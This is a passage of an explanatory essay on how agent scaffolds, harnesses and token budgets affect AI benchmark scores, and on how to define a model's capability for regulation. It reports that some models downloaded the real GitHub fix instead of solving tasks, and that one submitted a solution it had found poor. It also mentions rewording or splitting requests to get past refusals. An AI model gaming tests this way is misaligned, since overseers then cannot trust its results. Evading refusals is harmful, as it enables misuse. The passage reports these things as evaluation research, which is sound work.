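One possible reason, judging from the transcripts, is that Claude Code and Codex are mostly for working with a person who checks in from time to time, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report and an offer to do more "if you want". Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a plan, found at the last step that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR considers its connections to the two products somewhat rough, and thinks small changes, such as prompting the models not to give up early, might help moderately.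 It also used plain GPT-5, not the version OpenAI had trained for Codex.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two coding models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the model fixed, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and all but the largest difference could have been chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had a typical way of failing that was the same for both models. OpenCode, for example, tended to idle until it ran out of time.

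Some of an eight-point difference could be chance, because an agent's score varies from run to run even when nothing about the agent changes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points. Most comparisons of scaffolds run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so they can't separate the scaffold's effect from this variation. In October 2026, Liu and Han published a comparison that separates the two. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs without changes.

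Of the three harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode have special tools for searching and editing files, long instructions and automatic shortening of the transcript. The third, mini-SWE-agent, is a bare loop with none of these. All the runs were offline because, in early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

The table gives success rates for the four models that Liu and Han ran on their larger set of about 445 bugs. A cell with two numbers shows the results of repeated runs.

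| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

Averaged over these models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about 1.2 points. On the 45 hardest bugs, where Liu and Han expected the harness to matter most, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as repeating the run with the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%.

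Two combinations of model and harness stand out. OpenCode lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 8 to 9 points, apparently because some of the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt it to continue. On the 45 hard bugs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best with OpenCode, scoring 14 points higher than with mini-SWE-agent over two runs. So the same harness can help one model and hurt another. But 45 bugs is a small sample, and a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

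### Larger gaps on general tasks

GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions and then tested five models in three scaffolds on the benchmark's two easier levels, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, gave the same model three roles: dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing progress. The third had the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out in a fresh prompt.

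The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and the worst scaffold for each model.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, all errors counted as wrong | Level 2, faulty runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

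Opus gained 28 points, from 56% with ReAct to 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, but the gain falls to 14 if errors count as wrong answers. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that Starace's software couldn't read, mostly when Opus and Sonnet ran in the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong penalizes the scaffolds for a fault they didn't cause. Excluding them could inflate the gain, because the fault occurred when a model fetched a web page, and questions that need a web page may be harder than the rest. When Starace kept only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed at least once, the gaps were close to the smaller figures. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

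The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. With the faulty runs removed, Starace's statistical model implies that Planner-Actor-Rater multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by about 3.3 compared with ReAct, and planning first multiplied them by about 3.6. The two scaffolds with identical tools performed about equally well, so the gap between them and ReAct may have more to do with searching versus browsing than with the roles given to the model.

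Starace had also planned to let the models reason before answering but turned this off because the costs were unpredictable. Turning it off could favour scaffolds that make a model plan, since a reasoning model might plan anyway. Liu and Han saw a result consistent with this when they turned off reasoning for one Qwen model. Its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose 2 to 3 points in the two larger harnesses, though only on the small set of 45 bugs.

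*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses existing results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on the accuracy and cost of 18 models across benchmarks in programming, web browsing and science. Most of the benchmarks have results from both a general-purpose scaffold and a specialist one designed for that benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year as models improve, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

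After allowing for price and benchmark difficulty, Gundlach and colleagues found that the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. Liu and Han, by contrast, found that changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the harness. The results may differ because Liu and Han compared three general coding tools, all competent at the task, while Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialist designs with one general-purpose scaffold. A specialist design may also fit its benchmark so closely that the gain wouldn't carry over to ordinary work.

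The effects varied by benchmark and model. On the science benchmark ScienceAgentBench, a self-debugging scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold improved some models and made others worse. Only about 58% of model pairs ranked in the same order under both GAIA scaffolds, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

### Why the studies disagree

A weak baseline makes other scaffolds look better. Gundlach and colleagues note that their results are all relative to one general-purpose scaffold, and that many designs would have looked much better against a scaffold without tools. METR's 2026 baseline was strong because it compared Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, the scaffolds in which its early measurements had suggested each model did better. In 2024, METR could have reported a larger improvement just by using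 AutoGPT as its baseline.

Some of the apparent difference between scaffolds comes from how well they were connected to the test. Liu and Han describe *Claw-SWE-bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran five harnesses with one model and found a spread of 27.4 points. One harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. METR found a smaller problem of this kind in its own scoring software, which rejected correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks. METR rescored those runs.

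The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. Nearly everything in a programming project is text that a model can read, change and test from a command line, so a model that uses the command line well has most of what it needs. GAIA questions can depend on web pages, spreadsheets and other files, and a model whose scaffold has a poor search tool may never find the fact needed to answer the question. That would explain why the gaps on GAIA are larger than in most of the programming studies, even if the arrangement of the loop makes little difference.

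Programming scores can depend heavily on the scaffold when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of a harness with a context window of 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of what Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts. One version supplied the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the second version, the number of bugs completely fixed rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same settings also helped three other models. A larger total token budget doesn't always help as much. When METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the time horizon barely changed.

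A model can also become dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), who found that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Claude benefits in a similar way from being trained inside Claude Code, because that pairing did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. The newer evidence from programming shows at most a small advantage. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code scored about 2 points higher than the other harnesses on the larger set of bugs, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it did no better on the hard ones.

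Cost varies more than accuracy because every call resends the whole prompt, which consists of a fixed part (instructions and tool descriptions) and the growing transcript. If the fixed part has P tokens and each step adds d more, then n steps send a total of

nP + d · n(n − 1)/2

tokens to the model. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a few dozen extra steps can outweigh much shorter instructions. Liu and Han measured a fixed part of 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, Claude Code took 104 steps per task and mini-SWE-agent took 141. If each step added 500 tokens in both (a made-up figure), Claude Code would send about 4.4 million tokens and mini-SWE-agent about 5 million, despite its tiny prompt. In the actual runs, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses with that model.

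The extra tokens don't necessarily improve the result. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved bug cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the number solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* cites a more extreme case from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that used about 65 times as many input tokens.

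### Do better models need scaffolds less?

None of the 2026 studies ran a model without any loop, so they can't show how much the simplest scaffold adds. Without a scaffold, a model can't do a task that requires changing something in the world, and a better model does more with the same scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model just a command line, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fixed about 71% of the bugs and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 93% of nearly the same set. It is still unclear whether better models benefit less from more elaborate scaffolds.

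In programming, the scaffold's effect probably does shrink as models improve. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied the parts of a harness, or scaffold, separately for four models. Ready-made tools for searching and editing helped the models that were poor at using a command line. Models that were good at it did better, and at lower cost, with the command line alone, because they could combine several changes in one request. Planning helped models that gave up too early. Further training can remove these weaknesses, which makes the parts of the scaffold that compensate for them unnecessary.

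Results from stronger models support the same conclusion. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, then its command line, and then replaced the whole harness with a release from a year earlier. After each change, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, stayed within one of its usual total. A sample that small could miss a real loss, but it is unlikely to have missed three separate ones. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested one fixed model with 35 releases of a harness. According to Liu and Han, the releases brought no significant gain in scores, while token use nearly doubled.

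Percentage points exaggerate how much the scaffold's effect shrinks as models improve, because a model that already succeeds 93% of the time can gain at most 7 points. In Liu and Han's larger set, Opus 5.5 scored 2 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, or 29% fewer failures. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 3 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode, or 9% fewer failures. Both differences could be due to chance, but they show how a smaller gain in points can be a larger percentage reduction in failures. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues put their scores on a scale that stretches the top end.

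Starace predicted that the most capable models would have the smallest gaps between scaffolds, and tested this. On the easier questions, the three Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the statistical analysis rejected the prediction. Starace concludes that the gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

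That is a fair reading, but the results don't establish that the gap grows as models improve. If errors count as wrong answers, the gap on harder questions is 14 points for Opus and 20 for Haiku, which reverses their order. The unequal tools and the missing reasoning affect Opus as much as any other model. Gemini and GPT-5.5, which the software fault didn't affect, are both top models from their companies, but one had a gap of 17 points on the harder questions and the other a gap of 6. The safest conclusion from this experiment is that sensitivity to the scaffold varies a lot between models, for reasons that a general ranking of ability doesn't capture.

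A model can also be too weak to benefit. MemGPT and Voyager, the early memory systems, both did much worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that many enhancements start to work only once a model is large enough. In Starace's experiment, Haiku got 22.6% of the easier questions right when it had to write a complete plan first. Perhaps a scaffold helps most with tasks that a model can do with help but not alone, and those tasks would get harder as models improve. This would fit the results for Opus, which gained almost nothing from a better scaffold on easy questions and a lot on hard ones, but one experiment with unequal tools is weak evidence. The leaderboard data can't settle the question because Gundlach and colleagues had too little information about changes over time. They guess that scaffolds will stay as important as they are or become more so.

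Better models may also take on longer tasks than the ones in these programming comparisons. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research and development. Of the 45 hardest bugs in Liu and Han's study, 42 would take a person between one and four hours. Even at that length, mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens its transcript, ran out of context window in 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B, while the other two harnesses lost at most one attempt this way. This made little difference to the scores, because the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too. On a task several times as long, a model capable of finishing the work could fill its window well before the end, and would then need a scaffold to select what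 to keep.

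## Does a capability belong to the model or to the whole system?

Starace got very different GAIA scores from Claude Opus 4.7 by changing only the scaffold, so a rule for models "capable of" a task needs a way to choose between those scores. People who build, test and regulate AI use "capable" in at least three ways.

On the plain-prompt view, a capability is what the model does when someone simply asks. On the best-elicitation view, it is what the model could do with the best prompts, tools and scaffold anyone might give it. On the whole-system view, it is a property of the model, scaffold, budget and setting together, so asking what the model can do on its own is an incomplete question.

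The plain-prompt view is practical because its tests are cheap, easy to repeat and close to what most users see. But a plain prompt can miss abilities the model already has. A model may refuse a direct request for malware and comply with a reworded one, and the new wording presumably didn't teach it to program. Even a plain-prompt test depends on more than the model's weights. The weights only turn a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token, so somebody has to choose a rule for picking tokens before the model can answer.

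### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt philosophers' accounts of human ability to language models and arrive at a careful version of the best-elicitation view. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps that ability even in a badly lit room, where he makes mistakes. For a language model, the architecture and parameters correspond to Kevin, and the prompt, sampling method and scaffold correspond to the lighting.

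This suggests a simple definition: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners assume something like this, but they reject it because it counts coincidental successes as capabilities. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model hasn't added the numbers. Kevin might likewise score perfectly because he has seen every vase before and memorised the labels.

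So they add a requirement. A model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it is "trying" to. They use "trying" to mean that aiming at X is the best explanation of the model's output, without claiming that models have intentions. One way to test for trying is to change the input. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model told to output 57 fails the first check.

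Harding and Sharadin treat the boundary between a model and the scaffold around it as largely a convention. They suggest that if evaluators hold some feature of the scaffold fixed in every test, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model, and that a complex scaffold chaining many calls together amounts to a new model. By that rule, a developer that tested its weights only inside its own coding product could count the product's loop as part of the model. A start-up running the same weights in a different loop would then have a different model. Regulators have to draw this boundary in the text of the rule, because philosophy can't settle it for them.

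### Capabilities and affordances

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, start from the system instead. The team, from the testing organisation Apollo Research, counts prompts and retrieval databases as parts of an AI system along with the weights. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that the surroundings offer the system, such as internet access, and define three sets of capabilities:

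- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do after obtaining more affordances from where it is.

A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual capability. Six-digit addition is a reachable capability for a model that can't add two six-digit numbers itself but can browse the web, because it could find an online calculator.

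In this scheme, a new affordance adds to a system's contextual or reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. A new prompt or database can change absolute capabilities too. For example, a system prompt containing the manual for hacking software could give the system offensive skills that the model lacks. This distinction is hard to apply to an agent, because the same manual might be in the prompt or on a web page that the agent can open. In practice this may not matter much, since Sharkey and colleagues recommend a new audit whether the change is to the affordances or to the prompt or database.

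A bigger difficulty is that the phrase "any hypothetical affordances" sets no limit on cost. The affordances could include a human expert who does the work when the model sends an email, so a usable definition needs to limit how much they can cost.

### A formula with a budget

Let q be a task and b the resources of some actor, including money, skill, time, data and the kind of access they have to the model. Let S(b) be the set of scaffolds that this actor could build or obtain, and afford to run. The capability of a model with weights θ, for that actor and task, is then the highest success probability over those scaffolds:

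C(θ, q, b) = max_{Σ ∈ S(b)} P(success on q | θ, Σ)

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a small-scale version of this maximum in *When Agents Fail*. They ran several models in four general-purpose harnesses and, for each model and benchmark, compared the other harnesses with the one that scored best. The ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model, so testing every model in the same harness would not have found the maximum for each.

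The maximum also accounts for cases where extra information or tools make a system perform worse. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes mathematically between what a system's information and tools allow in principle and what it can carry out within a budget. Suppose the correct answer depends on whether two hidden bits differ. A system that sees only one bit will be right half the time, however long it computes. Showing it the other bit makes a perfect score possible, but on a tight budget the better-informed system may still do worse than the old one. In the formula, extra options never lower C, because an actor can leave out a tool that makes the agent worse.

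Three things follow from the formula, and some invented figures for a task such as finding a flaw in a program illustrate them.

| Scaffold | How an actor gets it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public loop | Free download | 20% |
| Custom tools | $20,000 of specialist work | 45% |
| Custom tools and a private database of past flaws | Not for sale | 70% |

The value of C depends on the actor. With the same weights, C is 20% for a hobbyist, 45% for a company that can pay the specialist, and 70% for an intelligence agency that owns the database.

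A model's capability can also rise while its weights stay fixed. If the specialist publishes the custom tools, the hobbyist's figure immediately goes from 20% to 45%. Cheaper inference can have the same effect by making longer runs, or more of them, affordable. A statement of what a model can do therefore needs a date.

A test gives only a lower bound on capability, because testers can try only some of the scaffolds in S(b) and may miss the best one. A team that tried only the public loop would report 20% for everyone. Sharkey and colleagues likewise argue that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also concludes that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

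The lower bound holds for a particular actor only if that actor could get the scaffold used in the test, so we can't infer the hobbyist's minimum from the agency's 70%. Test scores are also noisy, and the highest of many tends to be too high. Testers should rerun the highest-scoring scaffold on new tasks before they treat its score as a lower bound.

### What an actor could elicit in a given time

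In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss capability gains that come from outside the base model. They describe a model's absolute ceiling as increasingly hard to determine and observe that developers are moving to a different question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This is the actor-relative standard, and the formula is one way to make it exact.

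To apply it, a developer first describes an actor, such as a criminal group with five programmers, $50,000 and three months. Testers then need at least that much skill, money and time for the task in question. If testers with far more resources fail, the group would probably fail too. Sharkey and colleagues similarly suggest using fine-tuning to find an approximate upper limit on what prompting alone could achieve. The developer also has to allow in advance for scaffolds that other people will publish during those three months.

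Parts of this standard already appear in the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models, not systems, but its opening principles extend the assessment to foreseeable system architecture, other software and inference compute.

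Goemans and colleagues doubt that a developer could anticipate everything downstream actors might elicit, even with this standard. The hardest case to anticipate is what they call asset gain, where an actor combines the model with something the developer lacks, such as classified data or a list of undisclosed software flaws. A developer could test for this only with the help of whoever holds the asset.

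The standard also measures something slightly different from a model's ability. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model. The claim about the programmers might be true even if the claim about the model is false, for example if the model supplies the pieces and a person puts them together. For most questions about misuse, the claim about people is the one that matters. But it raises the question of how much the model contributed, which requires a comparison with the same actor working without it:

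uplift = C(θ, q, b) − C(no model, q, b)

The last term is the actor's chance of success with the same resources but no model. If the criminal group would have succeeded without the model, C can be close to 100% and the uplift close to zero.

### Four hard examples

The three views come apart most clearly in cases where the scaffold does an unusual share of the work.

| Example | Plain prompt | Best elicitation | Whole system |
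|---|---|---|---|
| A model with a calculator | Can't do the sum | Can, if a calculator counts as elicitation | The model and calculator can |
| An agent whose memory file holds the solution | Can't do the task | Can, unless the definition excludes coincidences | The agent can, on this task |
| A weak model that samples 1,000 answers against a perfect checker | Almost always fails | Can | Can, at the price of the samples |
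| A skill that training moves from scaffold to weights | The model has gained a capability | No change | Depends on who already had the scaffold |

One way to locate a capability is to replace or remove parts of the system and see whether it still succeeds. When a language model uses a calculator to add two six-digit numbers, the calculator does nearly everything, and a short script that copied the numbers into it would do as well as the model. The same script would fail on a word problem, because it couldn't work out which numbers to add. If a system still succeeds when a trivial program replaces the model, the capability comes from the scaffold, and if it still succeeds without the tool, the capability comes from the model. Often the system fails after either change, and then it is misleading to credit the model or the tool alone. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about benchmark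 scores, noting that a harness with a lot of task-specific support may be contributing part of the solution.

If the agent that fixed the kernS bug had saved the finished patch in its notes, it would succeed at once when given the same bug again. This is a serious problem for a best-elicitation view without restrictions, because the best prompt for any task is one that contains the answer. On that view, every model that can copy text would have every capability that comes down to producing text.

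Harding and Sharadin's condition rules this out. If the bug is changed and the agent still pastes in the old patch, it is evidently not aiming at repair. They would still allow it an ability specific to its deployment, just as Kevin could earn a living from an auctioneer who only handles vases Kevin has seen. How the formula treats the file depends on whether the actor could get hold of it. A hobbyist who can't fix the bug can't write the file either, but might download it. This hardly matters for a patch. If the file held instructions for a weapon, the agent's success would be dangerous whoever deserved the credit, although an actor who could have read the file directly would get little uplift from the model.

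**A thousand samples.** Let the model's chance of a correct answer be p = 0.5% each time. With n independent samples and a checker that never makes a mistake, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

At a cent per sample, a batch of 1,000 costs $10. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, sets a minimum success probability for a capability, to separate stable skill from lucky guesses. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts would fall below any sensible minimum, but the same model with the checker and 1,000 samples would meet almost any minimum.

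Whether a program can do a task depends partly on how many attempts an actor can pay for. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would probably produce any text, including a proof, yet it would be silly to say it can write one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a single correct answer 20 tokens long, UNIFORM succeeds about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, and no actor can pay for that many.

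The calculation needs the value of p for the specific task, not an average across tasks. A model that scores 0.5% on a benchmark may have a 0.5% chance on every problem, or it may solve one problem in 200 every time and never solve the others, in which case extra samples don't help. The calculation also depends on having a checker. Computer code has tests and a formal proof has a proof checker, but the only way to check a new chemical process may be to run it in a laboratory, where a thousand failed attempts would cost far more than $10.

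Training can move a skill from the surrounding system into the model's weights. Say a company writes a checklist and review loop that raise a model's success rate on some task from 50% to 80%. The developer then trains a new version on records of that loop, and the new version scores 80% from a plain prompt. On the plain-prompt view, the model has improved a great deal, while on the best-elicitation view, 80% was available all along. By the formula, nothing has changed for the company that wrote the loop, but everyone who lacked it has gone from 50% to 80%. The formula gives the most useful description because the release has spread the skill to new people. A rule based on plain prompts would pick up the new version but would have missed the company's agent, which already performed just as well.

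### The case for speaking of a model's capability

We can still say that a model can do something. How much salt dissolves depends on the liquid and its temperature, but chemists list solubility as a property of salt and state the conditions. C is similar. With the available scaffolds held fixed, each model has a curve showing how success on a task rises with an actor's resources, and "the model's capability" can be shorthand for that curve. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured test conditions. Engineers also still talk about agents this way. In *Phronix* (2026), the model supplies capability, the tools supply action and the memory supplies continuity.

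There is good evidence for attributing capabilities to the model. Voyager's library of programs did not make up for replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and in Liu and Han's trials, changing the model affected twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own argument, that the model might remain the main place to intervene, because many of the celebrated demonstrations of scaffolding used models at or near the frontier. One was Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown security flaw. They reply that cheap gains outside the model increase the number of actors who can do harm, even if the best models still determine the maximum capability. That reply supports adding other rules to those aimed at models, which they don't propose dropping.

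Attributing a capability to the model is also practical. A few companies train frontier models, while almost anyone can write a scaffold, so one finding about the weights can inform thousands of people who build on them. But a single score is misleading when it is reported without the test conditions. In the GAIA results that Gundlach and colleagues analysed, the ranking of models often changed with the scaffold, so one score per model may not be enough to compare them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that developers post-train models with particular harnesses, so even a bare prompt is not neutral between models.

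### Matching the definition to the rule

Testing a model with only a plain prompt or a minimal agent loop suits rules that have to sort many models quickly, such as a requirement to report standard test results. If the model gives dangerous help in such a test, that is strong evidence of the capability, because no elaborate elicitation was needed. A negative result is weaker evidence, since it mainly shows that the easiest method didn't work.

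When a developer is deciding whether to publish weights, the best-elicitation view is the right starting point, applied to capable misusers over a long time horizon. The developer can't recall the weights, and the set of scaffolds will keep growing. Anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it, so the maximum has to cover every version of θ that the actor has the resources to produce. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that success after fine-tuning with very few resources is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability.

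A rented model is different because the developer controls access. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, much as a vase in bubble wrap is still breakable, but the filtered system can't use it. A rule about what customers can do through the service should require testing the model with its real filters and a customer's level of access. A rule about the security of the model's weights should require testing without the filters, because a thief would remove them. Customers of the start-up's bug-fixing agent will use one particular combination of model, tools and permissions, so a rule about the product's safety should require a test of that combination.

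When a developer uses an agent only inside the company, it knows the scaffold and the budget and doesn't have to guess at them. The relevant actor is the developer itself, which may have more compute, better tools and more expertise than any outsider in its threat model. A test that measures only what a criminal group could elicit in three months would understate what the company's own agent can do.

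## Can tests of a model predict how an agent built on it will behave?

Developers and government institutes usually test a model before they know which agents people will build on it. They use the results to predict what such an agent will be able to do and whether it will keep the model's safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. Either prediction can fail while the other holds. For example, a better search tool may make an agent much more capable without changing what it refuses to do, while a scaffold that splits requests into small pieces may weaken its refusals without adding any new skill.

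### Choosing a scaffold and a token budget

Evaluators who want to compare models often run them all in one simple scaffold, because a scaffold tuned for one model could put the others at a disadvantage. Tuning also takes time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less tuning for the others. Results may also depend on the simulated environment where the agent works. To find out whether they do, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea independently built two environments for a joint test of agents, after agreeing on the main features of the scaffold (Singapore AISI, 2026).

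Every test also has a limit on tokens or time, and a model that reaches the limit fails even if it could have finished with more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these limits matter. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same ReAct loop. The loop condensed the transcript whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct.

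The table compares each benchmark's usual token limit with the limit in this study. The gain is the average over the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
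| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains need some caution. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems, and it varied a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it wasn't. Both figures count a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A user without an answer key would have to choose one submission, and when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

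The team also had results from 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit, so even this test didn't show the best they could do. Newer models also tended to benefit more from a high limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A test with a token limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore underestimate this year's, and by a growing amount if nobody raises the limit.

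McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against inference compute instead of a single score. The top of the curve is relevant to a wealthy actor and the bottom to someone with little money. But the curve covers only one scaffold, which the researchers deliberately kept simple to find a lower bound on performance that others could reproduce.

### Allowing for better scaffolds later

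A test uses the scaffolds and budgets available at the time, but people may use the model for years afterwards. A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, taking precautions once the model's score comes within a certain distance of a dangerous level. Matching the abilities of potential misusers, as the EU's code of practice requires, is a starting point, but those abilities will also grow.

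The margin may have to be large. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whose work Starace cites, forecast the capabilities of agents separately for low and high elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. A developer that was worried about scores above 50% and ran only the weaker test would have needed a margin of 17 points to catch this model. Forecasts based on weak elicitation also predict that agents will reach a given score later than they actually do. If scores rise by 20 points a year (a made-up rate), a gap of 29 points makes the forecast date almost a year and a half too late.

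One way to estimate part of the margin is to look at how fast the score is still rising when the test ends. McFadyen and colleagues calculate this slope as

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where B is the token limit and y is the score with a given number of tokens. Suppose a model scores 37% with 5 million tokens and 40% with 10 million. The slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If testers expect misusers to be able to afford 100 million tokens before the next test, they should allow about 10 points for the larger budget alone.

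Extrapolating like this assumes the curve keeps its slope, but it could level off or get steeper. Testers also have to allow for better scaffolds, whose effect is harder to estimate. METR found no significant advantage for commercial coding products over its own scaffolds, while one of Starace's comparisons showed a gap of 28 points, so a margin that suits one kind of task may be much too small for another.

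### Do models keep their rank?

The ranking of models may be more stable than their scores. If model A beats model B in a simple test, a regulator might expect agents built on A to be more capable than agents built on B, without knowing by how much. People sometimes cite *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) as evidence for this, but that study is about a different question.

Ndzomga wanted to make agent tests cheaper, since one run on GAIA can cost up to $2,829. The method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to show which agent is better. The data covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. To test the method on a new scaffold, Ndzomga left out all the agents that used one scaffold, chose tasks based on the other agents' results, and checked how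 well the short test predicted the left-out agents' results on the full benchmark.

With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the short test explained 65% of the variation in full scores for a new scaffold, compared with 90% when the data included other agents with the same scaffold. Rankings were more stable. Ndzomga measured them with Kendall's τ, which, leaving out ties, is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

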